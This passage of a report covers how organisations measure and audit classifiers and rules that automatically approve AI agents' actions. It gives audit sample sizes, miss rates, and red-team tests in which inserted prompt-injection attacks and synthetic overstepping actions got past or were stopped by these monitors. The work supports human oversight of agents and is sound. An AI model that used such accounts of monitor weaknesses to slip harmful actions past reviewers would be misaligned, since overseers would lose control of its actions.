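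Each class needs its own record. Jarmak points out that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords and access keys. The record should include rejected and timed-out proposals, because leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is. It should also include changes that reviewers made before approving. If a reviewer approves every database query but first corrects which customers it covers, the approval rate is 100%, and clearing the queries automatically would let the error through every time.

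The team should decide in advance what track record would justify letting the layer clear more kinds of action. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to do so when people approve about 95% of actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. An approval rate also means little without the number of cases. With 9 approvals out of 10, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 98%, while with 90 out of 100 it is roughly 83% to 94%.

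Some classes of action will never build up enough evidence. An organisation that replaces access keys 40 times a year would need 75 years to record 3,000 replacements. It should keep a person in charge of such actions, however clean the record looks.

### How many audited actions a safety claim needs

Suppose a team audits *n* cleared actions, chosen independently at random, and finds none harmful. If a share *p* of all cleared actions is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

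Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 at this standard takes about 2,995 clean trials. With 520 trials, a system that does harm once in 1,000 trials would produce a clean result 59% of the time. The table applies the rule to a team that audits 36 actions a day.

| Actions audited, no harm found | Upper bound on the harm rate | Time needed |
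|---|---|---|
| 36 | About 8% | 1 day |
| 300 | 1% | 8 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 83 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.3 years |

An organisation that clears actions only when the chance of harm is below 1 in 20,000, as in the earlier cost example, would need 60,000 clean audits to confirm that rate. That would take this team more than four and a half years.

The bound applies to the share of cleared actions that are harmful, which differs from the miss rate. Suppose a layer clears 10,000 actions and blocks 10 harmful ones. Finding no harmful actions in an audit of 3,000 cleared actions is compatible with up to about 10 harmful actions among the 10,000, so the miss rate could be anything from zero to 50%.

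Measuring the miss rate directly requires many known harmful actions. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 from real sessions, which gave a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for its miss rate. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 600 cases.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the audited actions are independent. Actions from the same session often aren't, because an agent that misunderstands its task may make the same mistake repeatedly. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of actions per group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. With ten actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 audited actions are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. Auditing one action from each of many sessions avoids most of the problem.

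For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their tests and rely on other kinds of evidence. For a clearing layer, they could show that the sandbox makes the harm impossible, or that a backup the agent can't reach makes it reversible.

### When auditors make mistakes

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every harmful action they see. If they miss half, the true rate is about twice what they report, and the upper bound after a clean audit rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. The team would then need 6,000 audits to support a claim that the rate is under 1 in 1,000. If auditors caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the team would need about 22,000 audits, which would take 20 months.

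False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. They correct for both kinds of error with the formula

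true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the share of harmful items the labeller catches and *f* is the share of harmless items it flags. If auditors flag 0.15% of actions, catch half of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, the true rate is about 0.1%.

A formula cannot correct for an audit that catches nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a conversational agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The check responded only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A classifier wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the notes did not affect the check's verdict.

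An organisation that uses a classifier as an auditor has to measure how many known harmful actions the classifier catches. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that errors in the human labels used for this measurement carry over into the result. If the people who label the actions overlook the same harm as the classifier, the classifier will look more accurate than it is.

### Real, synthetic and adversarial test sets

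Test cases from different sources answer different questions:

| Source of cases | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | False blocks and common mistakes, in their real proportions | Few harmful actions, and only those that someone noticed |
| Synthetic cases | Rare kinds of harm, in any number | The designers decide how hard the cases are |
| Adversarial cases | Resistance to someone who is trying to defeat the layer | No information on how often harm occurs in ordinary use |

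A layer that clears nothing harmful in one test set may still clear harmful actions in another set. Kaur found that the prompts in two chatbot safety tests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues evaluated OpenAI's Auto-review on synthetic cases as well as real ones, because the company's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

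| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests approved, among those that users had approved | 99.1% |
| All real actions allowed, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Synthetic overstepping actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection attacks denied, three main categories | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection attacks denied, all categories | 90.2% |
| Runs with at least one denied action, on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test | 96.1% |

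The MonitoringBench figure may overstate the classifier's performance, because denying any action in a run counts as a success, even if the denied action was harmless or came after the damage. If the classifier wrongly denied 0.9% of harmless requests, a run with 50 of them would have a 36% chance of counting as caught because of these errors alone. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of cases in each test, so nobody outside the company can calculate how precise the results are.

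During a two-week pilot, Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the attacks Apollo shared and those it withheld. The miss rate for new attacks may be higher than 7%, because Anthropic could adjust the classifier to the attacks it had seen. Anthropic also warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

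Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts are all independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are closely related, and if each scenario is counted as a single trial, the bound is about 4%.

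The choice of unit can affect the results of other tests too. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an AI evaluation method that produced no false alarms. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9% when the results are counted over 20 components, but 5.4% when the same results are divided into 54 finer units. A developer should therefore choose the unit before seeing the results.

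Even the perfect score is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or in about 2 of 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The classifier and auto mode's other safeguards could hardly have lowered that rate.

The same test is more informative about Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the layer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may do better. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both companies' agents, so the test left out any protections in the companies' own browser products.

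### Retesting after a change

A new model or a new rule can make earlier results obsolete. Jarmak notes that a track record applies to one combination of model, prompt and surrounding software, and may no longer apply if any of them changes. If a full audit takes 83 days and the vendor updates the classifier every two months, each version will be replaced before its audit is finished.

Running the old and new versions on the same past actions and judging only those on which they disagree is much quicker than judging every action. If the versions differ on 50 of 10,000 actions, those 50 are enough to count how many misses the change removed and how many it added. The team should report both numbers, not only the net change. It should also add every confirmed incident to the set of past actions used for these tests.

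This works less well when the agent changes, because a new agent may propose actions that the old logs don't contain. The layer should then run in shadow mode again for a while. New rules can also be tested in shadow mode. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) has a separate switch for enforcement, so administrators can see how a rule would affect real traffic before it blocks anyone.

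### Choosing which actions to audit

A random audit sample is easy to interpret but consists mostly of harmless actions. Suppose a layer clears 9,500 routine actions and 500 riskier ones in a day, and the team can audit 36. A random sample would include about two of the riskier actions. If the team audits 18 from each group instead, it reviews far more of the riskier actions but has to reweight the results.

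Each audited routine action then represents about 528 actions, and each riskier one about 28. If the auditors find two harmful actions, both in the riskier group, the estimate is 2 × 28 = 56 harmful actions, or 0.56% of the total. The unweighted share, 2 out of 36, would be 5.6%, ten times too high. The estimate is still rough, because finding one more harmful action, in the routine group, would raise the estimate by 528.

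Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version at Pinterest. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that every item has some chance. To estimate the overall rate, the system divides each sampled item's contribution by that item's chance of selection. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the estimates usually become less precise but not biased. A clearing layer could use an action's blast radius in place of views. Pinterest can also break one sample down by country or by part of the site, and an organisation could break down its audits by allow rule or agent.

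Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, and reports that this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Before relying on the results, the company checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three people. An organisation that copies this for a clearing layer should be careful about using the same model to clear actions and audit them, because the model would probably repeat its mistakes in the audit.

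The team has to draw the sample from a log of everything the agent changed. A sample of the classifier's decisions would leave out actions that skipped the classifier, such as the file edits in the stress test of auto mode. Pinterest gives items without a risk score the day's median score, which keeps them in the sample.

### Planted cases for reviewers and auditors

Planted cases measure how many harmful actions people catch. The team puts a realistic harmful proposal into the normal queue, makes sure that approving it has no effect, and records the reviewer's decision. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the team should tell them the answer afterwards. The results also provide the value of *r* for the audit formula.

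One planted case a week gives 52 results a year for each reviewer. If a reviewer catches half of them, the 95% interval is about 14 percentage points on either side, which is too wide to judge one person fairly. Ten reviewers together would produce 520 results, narrowing the interval to about 4 points on either side. Planted cases may also make reviewers more alert, so the measured catch rate is probably a little high.

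### Keeping reviewers in practice

Automatic clearing may weaken the skills of the people who handle the remaining cases. In the snapshot of Auto-review, users would see 3 requests instead of 720. They would spend more time on each but have much less experience of what normal requests look like.

Jarmak traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial process control, *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn how a system normally behaves, but operators must still step in when something unusual happens. Jarmak says that applying this to software agents is an analogy and hasn't been measured. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* also lists loss of routine practice among the established risks of automation, but doesn't estimate how quickly skill declines. The MASAI breast-screening trial doesn't settle the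 question either, because its radiologists kept reading ordinary mammograms.

An organisation can measure the effect on its own staff by giving reviewers planted cases of similar difficulty before the release and every few months afterwards. A falling catch rate would be a reason to give them more routine work. The random part of the audit sample is useful practice because it is mostly ordinary actions, so reviewers could take turns auditing instead of leaving it to a separate team.

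Reviewers also need enough time for hard cases. Jarmak cites research by Rosbach and colleagues (2024) in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from over-reliance on AI more severe, though no more frequent. A team that keeps its old target for reviews per hour once the layer clears the easy cases may cause the same problem.

### Logs, expiry dates and owners

The log should name the rule or classifier version that cleared each action. When someone finds a faulty rule, the team can then list everything else it cleared and look for similar damage. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends recording the facts the layer considered, an identifier for the policy, the outcome and the reason. The log should also include the exact command and any later reversal, so auditors can connect a decision with its consequences.

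Changes to the rules need a log too. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* saves each policy change and the record of it in a single step, so neither can exist without the other. It also distinguishes the saved version of a policy from the version in force. Without that distinction, an investigator might blame a new rule for an action that the old one cleared.

An allow rule might expire after 90 days if it is narrow and after a week if it is broad. The rule's author should check the commands it has cleared before renewing it. If nobody renews it, matching actions should go to the classifier, so that an expired rule doesn't suddenly fill the reviewers' queue. Rules that nobody uses will then expire without anyone having to remove them.

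The layer also needs a named owner, with a deputy to cover absences. The owner decides whether to widen or narrow what the layer clears, and must be able to stop the layer without asking the team whose work would slow down. Jarmak warns that naming someone who lacks such powers "assigns accountability without control". At Pinterest, an on-call owner gets an alert when the weekly estimate changes by more than the limit set for that policy.

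### Returning to full review

The organisation should decide in advance what would make it stop clearing a class of actions, because people under pressure to finish work can easily explain away a warning sign. Reasonable triggers include:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A cleared action causes serious harm | Stop clearing that class immediately |
| Auditors find two harmful actions in one week | Return the class to review and investigate |
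| Reversals or the number of cleared actions rise sharply | Audit an extra sample |
| The model, a tool or the agent's access changes | Run the layer in shadow mode until new tests pass |
| Log entries are missing | Stop clearing the actions that the log no longer covers |

The triggers should suit the size of the audit. With 36 audits a day and a harm rate of 0.1%, auditors who catch everything would find two or more harmful actions in about 3% of weeks, so the second trigger would cause one or two false alarms a year. If the harm rate rose to 1%, the trigger would fire in about 72% of weeks. A smaller audit would need a longer period to detect the same change.

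An unexpected rise in the estimate may also come from how the auditors labeled the sample. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, staff relabel the same sample and send experts the items that most influence the estimate. That is sensible for a gradual trend, but after a serious incident the owner should stop automatic clearing before checking the labels.

The measures that vendors watch most closely may not show an increase in misses. Trębacz and colleagues list the rates of escalation, approval and rejection, the added delay, user overrides and the commands most often flagged. These mainly describe how much the layer interrupts people. Auto mode's fallback to manual approval after repeated blocks has the same limitation, since a classifier that cleared everything would never trigger it.

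Full review also requires enough reviewers. A team used to 3 requests a day can't suddenly handle 720, and tired reviewers may stop fewer harmful actions than the faulty layer did. It is often better to return only the affected class to reviewers, or to block it until the team has fixed the problem. The team should occasionally practise returning a class to reviewers by switching off its automatic clearing for a day, which would also show whether they can still do the work.
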